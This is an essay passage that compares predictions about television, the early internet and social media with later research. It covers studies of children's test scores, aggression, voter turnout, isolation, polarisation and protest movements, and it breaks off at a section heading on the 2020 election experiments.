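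Sarnoff's words are too vague to score, but other broadcasters were more definite. *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow 2006) quotes Sig Mickelson of CBS, who in 1960 expected an "infinite broadening of the democratic process" and a public that understood the issues better. Two years later Frank Stanton, the head of CBS, promised a new link between Washington and the people. Some also hoped television would help education, and in 1952 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American stations, set aside 242 channels for educational television.

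The best-known attack came from Minow, the FCC's chairman. In *Television and the Public Interest*, a May 1961 speech to the National Association of Broadcasters, he invited station owners to watch their own programmes for a whole day and told them they would see a "vast wasteland". He objected to what was on, including a great deal of violence, but thought good television could be excellent. He told WNYC that the two words he had wanted people to remember were "public interest".

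The journalist Marie Winn disagreed with him about the cause. In *The Plug-In Drug* (1977) she argued that watching television harmed children whatever the programme, because it took them away from talk, play and reading. She also connected television with the fall in verbal scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test. Jerry Mander, a former advertising executive, went further in *Four Arguments for the Elimination of Television* (1978). He argued that nobody could reform television, because its faults were part of the technology, and that it would always serve the few people who controlled it.

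In *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), Neil Postman of New York University argued that television was turning politics, news, religion and teaching into entertainment. He thought junk programmes did little harm, but that television was dangerous when it took up serious subjects, because viewers would learn to expect all public argument to be amusing.

All four critics wrote when most American homes already had a television, so they were describing effects as well as forecasting them. Sarnoff did not have that evidence in 1939. The table restates both sides' claims in a form that evidence could disprove.

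| Who | Checkable claim |
|---|---|
| Mickelson (1960) and Stanton (1962) | People with television know more about politics and take more part in it |
| Minow (1961) | Television's effects depend on the programmes, so better ones would do good |
| Winn (1977) | Children who grow up with television have weaker verbal skills, whatever they watch |
| Mander (1978) | No change of programmes can make television beneficial, and it gives political power to whoever controls it |
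| Postman (1985) | Where television is the main medium, public argument becomes shorter, shallower and more like entertainment |
| Many psychologists and legislators, from the 1950s | Children who watch violence become more aggressive, and violent crime rises |

### Children's minds

The best test of Winn's claim about verbal skills uses a pause in American television licensing. The FCC stopped issuing licences in September 1948 because stations were interfering with each other's signals, and did not resume until April 1952. In a city that got its first station in 1954, a child born in 1948 had no local television before the age of six, while a child born in 1954 had it from birth.

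In *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007) analyzed test scores from a 1965 survey of more than 300,000 students aged roughly 11 to 18. They compared older and younger students in the same place and checked whether the gap in their scores depended on when television had arrived. They estimated that each preschool year with a television at home raised average scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, a unit based on how much students' scores ordinarily differ, and they ruled out a loss of more than about 0.03 per year. Over six preschool years, the best estimate is therefore a gain of about 0.12 standard deviations, and the worst plausible result is a loss of about 0.18.

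The gains were largest in reading and general knowledge, where Winn would have expected losses, though these gains were only marginally significant. Gains were also larger for children whose mothers had not finished high school and for those whose families did not speak English at home. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated how much each child's parents had probably read to them. A year of television raised scores by 0.09 standard deviations for children near the bottom of that range. For children near the top, the estimated effect was negative but not distinguishable from zero. They concluded that the effect depends on what television replaces, and a child whose parents read aloud every evening has more to lose from watching it.

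These results cover only preschool viewing in the 1950s, whereas Winn was also writing about older children watching the programmes of the 1970s. But the students in the sample reached college age between about 1966 and 1972, when SAT scores were already falling, so early viewing is a poor explanation for that part of the decline. In Winn's favour, students with more preschool exposure to television read slightly fewer books in the summer.

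The psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams and her colleagues studied older children in three small Canadian towns, which they called Notel, Unitel and Multitel. Notel had no television reception until the mid-1970s, Unitel had one Canadian channel, and Multitel had the American networks as well. The team tested children in all three towns just before Notel got television and again two years later. Williams reported the results at a 1980 conference, whose papers appear in Steinbring and Granzberg's *Telecommunications in Transcultural Perspective* (1980).

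If television caused the changes in Notel, its children should have become more like those in the other two towns, and on one measure they did. Williams and a colleague asked children in grades 4 and 7 to think of uses for common objects such as a newspaper. Notel's children did best at first, but two years later the towns did not differ. Television had no visible effect on vocabulary, a test of spatial ability, or a second creativity test that used drawings.

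The reading results are harder to interpret. Notel's second-grade boys began ahead of boys elsewhere and ended level with them, which is consistent with television slowing their learning. But its third graders ended behind those in Unitel and Multitel, who had grown up with television. Television alone can't explain why two years of it would do more harm than a whole childhood. It may have been more absorbing because it was new, or Notel may have had a weaker group of third graders or a different teacher. Children who had already learned to read well showed no later decline.

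Education Week (1988) reported the conclusions of researchers who had reviewed the whole field of research on television and children. They questioned the common claims that television mesmerizes children, shortens their attention, makes them passive or lowers their reading scores, but wrote that the nature of its impact on schooling "has yet to be determined".

Later studies that only compare heavy and light viewers often produce results less favorable to television. The Communication Initiative describes one in which each extra weekly hour of viewing at age two and a half was associated with 7% lower classroom engagement and 6% lower maths achievement. But parents who let toddlers watch a lot may differ in other ways that also affect how children do at school. Gentzkow and Shapiro avoided this problem by using the dates when stations opened.

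### Violence

Researchers have studied the warning about violence more than any other, and they still disagree about it. Josephson (1995), in *Television Violence*, a review published by the Canadian government, argues that it was right. She writes that violent programmes could make children more aggressive in several ways. Children may copy what they see or lose some of their inhibitions, and they spend less time with people who could teach them to settle quarrels peacefully. She cites a 1986 analysis of almost 300 studies, which found a larger effect for preschoolers than for older children up to about nine or ten. In adolescence, the effect grew for boys and dropped sharply for girls.

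Josephson grants that television is only one cause of aggression and that most children are not much affected. She argues that the children most affected are already prone to aggression. They may be a minority of viewers but "are likely to be the majority of aggressors", so a small average effect could still matter.

Two studies outside the laboratory support her. In Notel, trained observers watched children in the playground before television arrived and two years afterwards, and both physical and verbal aggression rose. California Healthline's *Less Television Viewing Leads to Less Aggression in Children, Study Finds* describes an American trial during the 1996–97 school year. Students at one school took six months of lessons about the media, gave up television, videos and video games for ten days, and then tried to limit them to seven hours a week. They reported 25% fewer acts of aggression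 than students at a second school. With only two schools, though, some other difference between them could explain the result, and students may have learned from the lessons what answers the researchers hoped for.

The Notel result has a similar weakness to the reading scores. After two years its children were more aggressive than those in Multitel, who had been watching the more violent American networks for much longer. Williams suggests that even a little television may be enough to have the full effect, and that Notel's children may have been excited by its novelty. Either could be true, but she predicted neither at the start, and one town is too small a sample to test them.

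Studies of other communities reached different conclusions. Television arrived on the South Atlantic island of St Helena in 1995, and researchers filmed children aged three to eight playing at two schools before then and again five years later. Psychology Rocks' *A natural experiment* (2017) reports that very little changed. But *The Impact of Television on Children's Antisocial Behavior* compares surveys of children in a community new to television at ages three to four and again at seven to eight, and reports that antisocial behaviour rose among boys. Children's behaviour changes between those ages anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of television's effect.

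The psychologist Jonathan Freedman, who reviewed the research in 2002 with a grant from the American film industry, argued that most of the studies did not support a causal link between television violence and aggression. Sceptics also point out that many experiments measured behaviour only minutes after viewing, and that hitting a doll in a laboratory is very different from assault. In 1982 Karen Hennigan and her colleagues used the licence freeze to compare crime in American cities and states that got television early and late. They found no consistent rise in violent crime, but they did find a rise in larceny, which few people had warned about.

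The epidemiologist Brandon Centerwall made the boldest claim, estimating around 1990 that television was responsible for about half of American homicides, or 10,000 a year. He relied on comparisons between countries, especially with South Africa, which had no television until the mid-1970s. The American murder rate then fell by more than 40% between 1991 and 2000, while children kept watching television. Other causes could have driven the fall, so television may still have had a small effect, but one as large as Centerwall estimated is hard to believe. The critics were probably right that violent programmes make some children more aggressive in everyday life, but they have not shown that television caused much serious violence.

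### Voting and civic life

The broadcasters who promised a better-informed democracy were wrong, at least about the United States. Gentzkow compared voting in about 3,000 counties, using the same differences in when television arrived. Because big cities usually got stations first and differ from the countryside in many ways, he also compared rural counties with one another. Some of them got television early only because they were within range of a big city's transmitter. Newton County, Indiana, for example, had no sizable towns but received its signal from Chicago.

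Television reduced turnout in midterm congressional elections by about two percentage points a decade. Gentzkow's preferred estimate is that by 1970 it had cut midterm turnout outside the South by 5.6 points, half of the total decline since the 1950s. It accounted for about a quarter of the decline in presidential years, but that effect was not statistically significant. Other versions of the statistical model give midterm losses of 4.1 to 9.5 points.

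This probably happened because people replaced newspapers and radio with television, which offered better entertainment and less news. Until 1963 the evening news on NBC and CBS lasted fifteen minutes, and the text of a 1950s newscast would have filled three columns of a newspaper's front page. Local coverage was even thinner, and in 1952 people in counties with television were less able to name the candidates running for Congress than people in counties without it.

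A related study by Bühler suggests that the loss was not inevitable. As television spread in Canada, some districts got a public station and others a private one, and turnout fell only in the districts with public television. Members of Parliament from districts with private stations were also more likely to speak and act for their constituents. These findings fit poorly with Mander's view, since the technology was the same in both kinds of district. They also fit somewhat poorly with Minow's, as one might have expected the public broadcaster to serve democracy better.

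Television also drew people away from community activities. Williams's team asked residents which local activities and places they had taken part in over the previous year. Among people who answered both times, the average in Notel fell 23% after television arrived, from 65.3 to 50.2, compared with 7% in Unitel and 8% in Multitel. The number of activities on offer hardly changed, but fewer people turned up, especially for sports. Older people in Notel had been unusually active before television, but afterwards they dropped out as older people did in the other towns.

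Olken also linked television to lower participation, in a much larger sample of more than 600 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. A typical village had 179 community groups, and villages differed in how many television channels they could receive. Each extra channel was associated with about 7% fewer groups and with lower attendance by the average adult. Similar results in places as different as Canada and Java make the decline in participation one of the better-supported effects of television.

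### Why Postman's claim is hard to score

Postman was more interested in how well people argued than in how many took part in public life, and there is no agreed measure of how well people argue. His main point of comparison was the 1858 debates between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas, which lasted for hours, but those were among the most famous debates of the century and are weak evidence of what ordinary political talk was like. By 1985 the United States also had no region without television to compare with the rest.

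Postman's theory itself makes his claim of a decline harder to test. He argued that a medium shapes people's idea of what counts as a good argument. If so, people raised on television would be poor judges of whether argument had got worse. His theory would fit whether or not they noticed a decline, so it has to be tested some other way.

Several studies test parts of Postman's argument. The political scientist Daniel Hallin found that the average time American presidential candidates spoke without interruption on network news fell from about 43 seconds in 1968 to about nine in 1988. That supports Postman's description of television, but viewers could still have read longer arguments elsewhere. Gentzkow's finding about candidates' names supports Postman's claim about political knowledge, though people can know a candidate's name without following an argument.

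The Javanese villages provide the closest thing to a direct test, since Olken had records of meetings there about a road-building project. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2010), fewer people attended where television reception was better, but just as many spoke and they discussed the same number of problems. This suggests that television reduced attendance without making the discussion worse. However, meetings about a village road are very different from national politics, and these got little media attention.

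The most striking evidence for Postman comes from Italy. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019) studied Mediaset, Silvio Berlusconi's commercial television network, which reached different towns at different times in the early 1980s and showed only light entertainment until 1985. People who had received it early were more likely to vote for Berlusconi's party when he first ran for office in 1994, and the difference lasted for five elections, almost two decades. It was concentrated among the heaviest viewers, who were the very young and the elderly. Those who had watched as children were less civic-minded as adults and scored lower on measures of cognitive skill. Durante and colleagues think this made them more open to Berlusconi's populist speeches.

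Postman would have recognised the Italian result, in which an audience raised on television entertainment helped put a showman in office. But he had said that junk television was harmless and serious television was the threat, and in Italy the harm came from game shows and soap operas. The Italian result also seems to conflict with the gains that Gentzkow and Shapiro found, possibly because Italian children already had public television and Mediaset may have replaced something more instructive. The Italian case partly supports Mander's forecast, because control of television did help one man to win power.

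### Sesame Street and Indian villages

*Sesame Street*, an American programme designed to prepare preschool children for school, began in 1969. Many families could not receive it well because in some areas it was on UHF channels, which had weaker reception than VHF. *Early Childhood Education by Television* (Kearney and Levine, 2019) compared children by the quality of local reception. Those with better access did better at school, particularly boys, but the estimates for their later education and work were too imprecise to show much. The Heckman Equation's *Lessons from Sesame Street* cautions that the study measured access to the programme and did not compare it with a good preschool.

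The result counts against Mander, who thought that no programme could redeem television, and against Postman, who argued that *Sesame Street* taught children to love television and not school. It supports Minow, but he also influenced it. In 1962 Congress passed a law he had backed that required new sets to receive UHF, where most of the educational channels were. Television might have been worse without his warning, but nobody knows by how much.

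Cable television had an even less expected effect in rural India. Robert Jensen and Emily Oster surveyed villages between 2001 and 2003, while some were getting cable for the first time. In *The Power of TV* (2009) they reported that after cable arrived, women were less likely to say that a husband could be justified in beating his wife or to prefer sons to daughters. They also had more say in household decisions, and fewer became pregnant. Part of the change in women's answers may have come from learning what to tell interviewers, but that would not explain the fall in pregnancies.

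Jensen and Oster thought that soap operas about city women, who had more freedom than the viewers, were part of the reason. Mander had feared something similar, that people would take their idea of life from images made by others, but most people would welcome the outcome here. Two years after television arrived in Notel, by contrast, children there had more traditional ideas about how boys and girls should behave, and the programmes of the time mostly showed men and women in traditional roles.

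### How the two sides did

Critics of television were most accurate about civic life, where studies mostly support them, and least accurate about children's minds. Enthusiasts were wrong about democracy and partly right about education, though the clearest educational success came thirty years after Sarnoff's speech and depended on a programme that commercial television had not produced. Winn, Mander and Postman gave no dates for most of their claims, so the accuracy of their timing can rarely be judged.

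| Forecast | Direction | Timing | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enthusiasts** | | | |
| Mickelson and Stanton: a better-informed public that takes more part | Wrong for turnout and for knowledge of candidates | No date | Wrong |
| Early hopes for education | Right for *Sesame Street* and probably for children with little help at home | Slow | Too high |
| **Critics** | | | |
| Minow: effects depend on the programmes | Right | No date | Unknown, because Congress acted |
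| Winn: weaker verbal skills whatever children watch | Wrong for preschoolers of the 1950s; open for older children | No date | Too high |
| Mander: television cannot do good, and it serves whoever controls it | Wrong on the first; partly right on the second | No date | Too high |
| Violence makes children aggressive and raises violent crime | Probably right on aggression; disputed on crime | No date | Far too high in Centerwall's version |
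| Postman: public argument turns into entertainment | Open, with some support | No date | Cannot be scored |

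## The internet before social media

Most critics of television wrote when nearly every home had a set, but people began forecasting the effects of computer networks long before ordinary households could join one. Their forecasts are therefore a harder test of foresight. The internet had about 14 million users in 1993, 361 million in 2000 and more than five billion by the mid-2020s, according to Quartz.

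### A report that backed the wrong machine

In 1982 the Institute for the Future, a Californian research organisation, published *Teletext and Videotex in the United States*, a study paid for by the National Science Foundation. Teletext sent pages of text one way to a screen in the home, and videotex let the user send something back. Walton (1982), in *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned*, reported the researchers' best estimate that close to 40% of American households could use teletext by the early 1990s. Hardly any did, and the best-known American videotex service, Viewtron, closed in 1986. (Videotex did succeed in France, where millions of people used the national Minitel system until the web replaced it.)

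The researchers' forecasts about use were much better. They described home banking, music on demand, programmers who worked from home at any hour, and news bulletins limited to the topics a household liked. They also warned that the systems would "carry a stream of information out of the home" about its occupants. According to a Pew Research Center retrospective, they expected the services to be fairly widespread by 1998, when about a quarter of Americans were online. They also forecast regular electronic referenda and the possible end of the two-party system, neither of which has happened.

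Wise found that Americans forecast devices better than effects, but these researchers were better at forecasting effects. They had probably thought about what households would want from cheap two-way information, which did not depend on the kind of terminal. But Pew chose its examples knowing how things had turned out. Walton, who could not know, chose mostly forecasts about schools, which have been less accurate. For example, the researchers expected families to take charge of their children's electronic schooling, but only about 3% of American children were home-schooled in the 2010s.

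### Promises, a dismissal and some warnings

John Perry Barlow, a Grateful Dead lyricist and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, wrote *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996) in anger at a new American law against indecency on the internet. He told governments, "You have no sovereignty where we gather." He named China, Singapore and the United States among the countries putting up guard posts against liberty, and forecast that these would work only for "a small time".

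Nicholas Negroponte, a founder of MIT's Media Lab, wrote in *Being Digital* (1995) that the digital age would triumph because it was "decentralizing, globalizing, harmonizing, and empowering". According to Elon University, he also predicted that in 2000 more people would be entertaining themselves on the internet than with the television networks. The journalist Frances Cairncross argued in *The Death of Distance* (1997) that distance would soon stop affecting the cost of communication. In *Byte ride to everywhere*, she compared the coming change to the one the car had brought, and described a father in Dublin who had used the internet to find the right hospital for a baby who needed a new liver.

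Clifford Stoll, an astronomer known for catching a hacker, wrote the most famous dismissal of the internet. In a February 1995 *Newsweek* article, reprinted in The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995*, he said that no online database would replace the daily newspaper and no computer network would change how government works. He replied "Uh, sure" to Negroponte's forecast that people would buy books and newspapers over the internet.

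Winner (1984), in *Mythinformation in the high-tech era*, argued that computers would add to the power of those who already had it, and that electronic records would make people easy to watch. Agre (1994), in *Surveillance and capture*, explained how organisations would collect such records. The political scientist Robert Putnam, in *Bowling Alone* (2000), blamed the decline of American community life partly on television and pointed out that the decline had begun long before the internet. He was more cautious about the internet, and left open whether it would turn out more like a better telephone or a better television. The law professor Cass Sunstein warned in *Republic.com* (2001) that people would use the web to hear only what they already agreed with.

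### What Stoll got wrong, and a larger sample

Stoll was wrong about newspapers, whose weekday circulation in the United States fell from 58 million in 1995 to about 21 million in 2022. Tait (2016) points out that *Newsweek*, which published his article, gave up print 17 years later (though it went back in 2014). He was also wrong about buying books and airline tickets online. But he mocked the claim that shops would become obsolete, and about 84% of American retail sales in 2024 still happened offline. He was right about teachers, and he described the problem of unedited, anonymous and abusive posts well. Elhefnawy (2022), in *A Generation On*, thinks people might remember Stoll as clear-eyed if he had argued only that the web would not be nirvana. Stoll later called the article a "howler" and said he had been trying to speak against the hype.

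Some publications have also attributed to him things he did not write. The Hustle introduces the article by quoting him as saying that hardware and software will "top out in the mid-90s". The article does not contain that quotation, yet Quartz also lists a mid-1990s plateau among his claims.

Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* is a less selective source, with more than 4,200 statements by about 1,000 people. Researchers compiled it in 2003 with the Pew Research Center. They spent a month listing 200 "Internet personalities" of the early 1990s, then eight months searching for those names in books, newspapers, magazines and online. Elon University says they collected any prediction they found from 1990 to 1995, whoever made it, and did not mark any of them right or wrong because it was too soon to judge most of them.

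The sample leans toward enthusiasts because people who were prominent in the internet's early years mostly liked it, although nobody chose these statements for being funny or prophetic. The researchers admit that Bill Gates and Negroponte are over-represented because they wrote whole books of predictions. The database also gives no hit rate, since someone would first have to restate and score the statements.

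The famous quotations leave out much of what Stoll forecast. According to Elon University, he also predicted in 1995 that managers would not connect everyone's desktop computer to the internet, which was wrong. But Elon's other entries for him include forecasts that libraries would never digitise all their books, which is true so far, and that people would fill extra bandwidth by sending larger files, which they did.

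### Could governments control the network?

China now has more than a billion internet users and still blocks Google, Facebook and many foreign news sites. The blocks can be bypassed, but they work because most people don't try. Starting in 2015, Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave about 1,800 university students in Beijing free tools for getting past the censorship. Nearly half never activated them, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news unless the researchers encouraged them.

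Governments can also turn the network off. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 deliberate shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. Technology Liberation Front's *Two declarations of independence* (2008) observed that governments had found ways to exercise authority online that Barlow probably did not imagine. Quartz's *The stirring, prescient, amazingly naive Declaration of Independence of Cyberspace* adds that Edward Snowden's disclosures showed governments could monitor nearly everyone's communications.

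Barlow was closer to the truth about copying, which he said would cost nothing and make the old information industries obsolete. American revenue from recorded music fell by half between 1999 and 2014, before paid streaming revived it. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules he was protesting against, so American users owed that freedom to a national constitution and its judges.

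### Did distance stop mattering?

Cairncross's central claim, the first on her list of 25 developments, was that distance would no longer decide what an electronic message costs (Laser Focus World, *The death of distance*). That narrow claim came true. The broader claim that many people took from the phrase "the death of distance", that location itself would matter less, has held up poorly. *Revisiting the death of distance* (Jacks, 2009) finds little sign of it in trade data. Anne-Célia Disdier and Keith Head pooled 1,467 estimates from 103 studies of trade and found that a 10% increase in the distance between two countries typically goes with about 9% less trade. The effect has not shrunk since the middle of the twentieth century.

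Some of that must reflect the cost of shipping goods, which the internet does not remove. But Bernardo Blum and Avi Goldfarb found that distance also affected which foreign websites Americans visited, even though visiting a website involves no shipping. For music, games and other products that depend on taste, a website in a country 1% farther away drew about 3% fewer visits. Distance had no effect for software. People near one another tend to like the same things, which may be why distance mattered even without transport costs. Crafts (2005), in *The ‘Death of Distance’*, found that cheap communication had greatly increased international trade in services, but that firms still gained from clustering together.

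*The big picture* (Layard, 1999) lists other predictions from Cairncross's book. Cairncross expected more people to work at home, but the share of American workers who mainly did so rose only from 3.3% in 2000 to 5.7% in 2019. Although the internet had made home working possible for years, employers did not try it widely until the pandemic. The share reached 17.9% in 2021 and was still 13.8% in 2023. Cairncross also expected more small companies, yet the share of American private-sector workers in firms with fewer than 500 employees fell from about half in 2000 to about 47% in 2019. She was broadly right that inequality would fall between countries and rise within them, though the growth of China and India explains much of the fall.

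### Did users become isolated?

Stoll wrote that computers "isolate us from one another", and Winner feared the same. In 1998 a study by Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University seemed to confirm this. The researchers had given computers and internet access to families in Pittsburgh and followed 169 people in 73 households through their first year or two online. Heavier internet users talked less with their families, had slightly smaller social circles, and became a little more depressed and lonely. The researchers called this a paradox, because people were using the internet mainly to communicate.

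The 1998 study had no comparison group without internet access, and the effects were small. In 2002 Kraut's team reported on 208 of the original participants after three years, and most of the harm had disappeared. The team also followed 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television. Among them, heavier internet use was associated with more social contact and better well-being. Outgoing people and those with plenty of social support gained, but introverts and people with little support tended to do worse. The change since 1998 may have come from users' experience, or from more of their friends being online by then. Either way, the 1998 result applied to a short period in the lives of new users.

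Better natural experiments mostly agree with the later result. After reunification, the German telephone company laid fibre-optic cable in parts of eastern Germany. The cable later turned out not to work with ordinary broadband, so households there went without it for reasons unrelated to how sociable they were. Stefan Bauernschuster, Oliver Falck and Ludger Woessmann compared them with connected households in 2008 and found no sign that broadband reduced social life. Children with broadband did more activities outside school.

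Putnam's concern was narrower, and it has more support. Andrea Geraci and colleagues compared British households at different distances from the telephone exchange, since those farther away had slower connections. Faster internet reduced volunteering and participation in associations and politics, but it did not change contact with friends and family. Their data run from 2005 to 2017, so social media may account for part of the effect. Television had a somewhat similar effect, reducing attendance at meetings more than contact between friends.

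Hopes that the internet would bring people together were not much more accurate. According to Elon University, researchers in 2004 asked experts about the statement that by 2014 the internet would greatly enlarge people's social networks and increase trust in society. The researchers wrote the statement to provoke discussion rather than as their own forecast. Over those ten years, the share of Americans who say that most people can be trusted did not rise, and it ended at just under a third.

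### Did people sort into like-minded groups?

Sunstein borrowed Negroponte's phrase "the Daily Me" for a newspaper that each reader fills with only what interests them. Negroponte liked the idea, but Sunstein thought it dangerous, because people who talk only with those who agree with them tend to end up more extreme. He sampled 60 political websites at random and found that 15% linked to sites with opposing views, while almost 60% linked to sites that shared their views.

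Lada Adamic and Natalie Glance found a deeper divide among bloggers around the 2004 election. They mapped the links between 1,494 American political blogs, and 91% of the links went to blogs on the same political side.

Links show what writers pay attention to, but most readers behaved differently. Gentzkow and Shapiro measured the news audience in 2009 with what they called an isolation index. They took the share of conservatives in the audience of the outlets that an average conservative uses, then subtracted the same share for an average liberal. If both sides used the same outlets the index would be 0, and if they had none in common it would be 100. For online news,

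60.6 − 53.1 = 7.5

The index was 1.8 for broadcast television news, 10.4 for national newspapers and 39.4 for the people with whom Americans discussed politics. Online readers were more divided than viewers of broadcast news, less divided than readers of national newspapers, and far less divided than people were in their political conversations. Most online readers got their news from a few large sites that both sides visited, and Gentzkow and Shapiro found no sign that the division had been growing.

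So Sunstein was right about the minority who wrote and read political blogs, but wrong about most readers of the early web. He may have been more accurate about hostility. Yphtach Lelkes, Gaurav Sood and Shanto Iyengar used differences in state laws that affected the cost of laying cable, and found that broadband made Americans somewhat more hostile to the other party in 2004 and 2008. Experiments that altered people's political feeds came later, with social media.

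### Winner, Agre and the question of who would use the machines

In 1984 Winner named multinational companies, public bureaucracies, intelligence agencies and the armed forces as the likely beneficiaries of computers. He warned that everyday transactions would leave "digitized footprints" that others could match and combine, even if nobody misused the systems. Agre, who had trained in artificial intelligence at MIT, explained why these footprints would keep multiplying. He thought "capture" was a better model of surveillance than the common picture of a secret policeman watching from outside. In capture, an organisation breaks an activity into standard steps and requires people to follow them, so that a computer can record each step as it happens. His examples in 1994 included trucks that reported from the road and warehouses that tracked stock by bar code, according to Elon University. The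 Washington Post's *He predicted the dark side of the Internet 30 years ago* (2021) credits him with seeing that many organisations would collect such data and that people would hand it over willingly.

In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that one data broker, a company that buys and sells personal records, held 3,000 categories of information on nearly every American consumer. The American government had also been collecting records of most domestic phone calls in bulk. In 2024 a federal judge found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, where it handled nearly 90% of American queries. Agre (1998), in *Yesterday's tomorrow*, had explained that once enough people adopt a technical standard, others gain by joining them, so competition tends to leave one winner. Agre (2002), in *Cyberspace as American Culture*, cited mergers and natural monopolies as evidence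 that the belief in a network that levels hierarchies was "spectacularly wrong".

Winner and Agre both began with the organisations that would buy the machines. Winner cited *Computers and Politics*, by James Danziger and colleagues, which showed that powerful groups usually adapted computers to keep control. He also collected older promises, including one from 1924 that electricity would decentralise power, much as Ford and Mumford hoped. Agre described two models of change. In one, new technology sweeps away old institutions. In the other, which he called digestion, people in existing institutions use it to do more of what they already do. He said only evidence could decide between them, and thought wholesale replacement might well be impossible.

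Negroponte based his forecasts on the machines and people around him. In *MIT Media Lab Founder On 30 Years Of Being Digital*, he told Corporate Board Member that he had been describing where he was living at the time more than seeing the future. This worked well for touchscreens and video on demand, which MIT had before the rest of the world, but poorly for forecasts about power, because most people do not spend their days in a laboratory with curious colleagues and visiting sponsors.

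Winner did worse when he had no studies to rely on. His evidence for isolation was a van of teenage girls each listening to her own Walkman, and a poker game where the players did the same. He also wrote that cash machines had largely done away with small local bank branches, but American banks had far more branches in 2009 than in 1984. His forecast that people under surveillance would become passive was at most partly right. Views of Wikipedia articles about terrorism fell abruptly after Snowden's disclosures in 2013, but few people would call internet users politically timid.

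People remember Winner and Agre partly because they were right. Other critics may have used the same method and been wrong, so these two cases can't show that the method works in general. But their reasoning led to specific claims that most enthusiasts of the time denied, so luck is a less likely explanation than it would be for a vague warning.

### The score

Enthusiasts were right that billions of people would get cheap access to information, which was a bold forecast in 1980. Most of their errors came from assuming that access would redistribute power. The least accurate forecasts came from people who dismissed the internet, including Stoll and Krugman, who compared its economic impact to the fax machine's. Critics' forecasts were most accurate about surveillance and the concentration of power, and weak on loneliness.

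| Forecast | Direction | Timing | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enthusiasts** | | | |
| 1982 report: households bank, work and get news through a network | Right, though on a different network | About right for 1998 | About right |
| Barlow: governments cannot control the network | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Negroponte: the internet entertains more people than the television networks in 2000 | Right | About twenty years early | Right in the end |
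| Negroponte: the network decentralises power | Mostly wrong | No date | Far too high |
| Cairncross: distance stops deciding the cost of communication | Right | Right | Right, but not for trade or location |
| **Dismissers** | | | |
| Stoll: the internet will not replace newspapers or change shopping | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong, though most shopping stayed offline |
| **Critics** | | | |
| Winner and Agre: more surveillance, and more power for the powerful | Right | No date | About right; too high on passivity |
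| Winner and Stoll: users become isolated | Wrong for most; partly right for introverts | No date | Too high |
| Putnam: a possible loss of community life | Partly right, for associations | No date | Cannot be scored |
| Sunstein: people sort into like-minded groups | Right for bloggers, wrong for most readers by 2009 | No date | Too high for the early web |

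## Social media

Facebook began at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to the general public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) reports that by 2021 more than half the world's people had a social media account, and the average user spent about two and a half hours a day on social media. Most forecasts about these platforms are less than twenty years old, so any judgment of their accuracy is provisional.

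### Forecasts from 2008 to 2024

In *Here Comes Everybody* (2008), Clay Shirky of New York University argued that the internet had made forming a group so easy that people could act together without an organisation behind them. He thought this would help harmful causes as well as good ones, and described girls who used a magazine's message boards to encourage one another's anorexia. When Iranians used Twitter to publicise protests against a disputed election in June 2009, he told an interviewer, "this is it. The big one."

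The political scientist Larry Diamond called tools such as social media "liberation technology" in 2010, though he warned that dictators could use them too. Within months, protesters who had organised partly through Facebook helped drive out the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt. Wael Ghonim, a Google employee who ran one of the Egyptian protest pages, told CNN in February 2011, "If you want to liberate a society, just give them the Internet."

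Evgeny Morozov, a writer from Belarus, had published *The Net Delusion* a few weeks earlier. He argued that authoritarian governments would use the internet for surveillance and propaganda, and that most of their citizens would use it for entertainment. In Iran, officials had posted photographs of protesters online and asked the public to name them. Morozov also cited research on East Germany, where people who could watch West German television were more content with the regime than those who could not.

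Sherry Turkle of MIT forecast a more private harm in *Alone Together*, also published in January 2011. After interviewing hundreds of children and adults, she argued that constant connection gave people the feeling of company without the demands of friendship, and that they were losing the habit of conversation. Turkle and Morozov had both been more hopeful about the internet in the 1990s and 2000s.

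In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt blamed smartphones and social media for a rise in mental illness among teenagers that began in the early 2010s. Most of the book is about that rise, but it also contains a forecast. Haidt proposed no smartphones before about 14, no social media before 16, phone-free schools and more unsupervised play. He expected teenagers' mental health to improve substantially within two years in a community where most parents and schools adopted all four.

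### What became of the protest movements

Shirky was right that social media would make protest easier to organise. The best evidence comes from VK, a Russian network similar to Facebook. Its founder first invited his fellow students in St Petersburg, so it spread sooner in the cities they came from. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova used this chance difference to compare cities, and found that those with more VK users had more and larger protests after the disputed 2011 parliamentary election. They also found that VK raised support for the government, as Morozov would have expected.

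Most of the Arab uprisings failed to bring democracy. In Egypt the army took power in July 2013 and the next month killed at least 800 people while clearing a sit-in in Cairo. Libya, Syria and Yemen fell into civil war. Tunisia became a democracy, but in 2021 its president suspended parliament and began to rule by decree. Ghonim withdrew his remark in a 2015 talk, saying that the tools that had united Egyptians against their president then helped divide them.

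The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci offered an explanation in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017). Earlier movements needed months of work to fill a square, and that work gave them leaders and practice in making decisions. A movement that fills a square in a week lacks both when the government offers to negotiate or starts to shoot. Figures collected by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth are consistent with this. About 65% of nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% of those after 2010 did. But armed campaigns also succeeded less often after 2010, so governments may have become better at resisting any challenge.

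Enthusiasts can point to newer cases in Bangladesh in 2024 and Nepal in 2025, where young protesters who organised online brought down the governments. The Nepalese protests began partly because the government had blocked social media. In early 2011 Shirky wrote that the political benefits would take years or decades to appear, which makes his forecast harder to refute than Ghonim's.

### The 2020 election experiments

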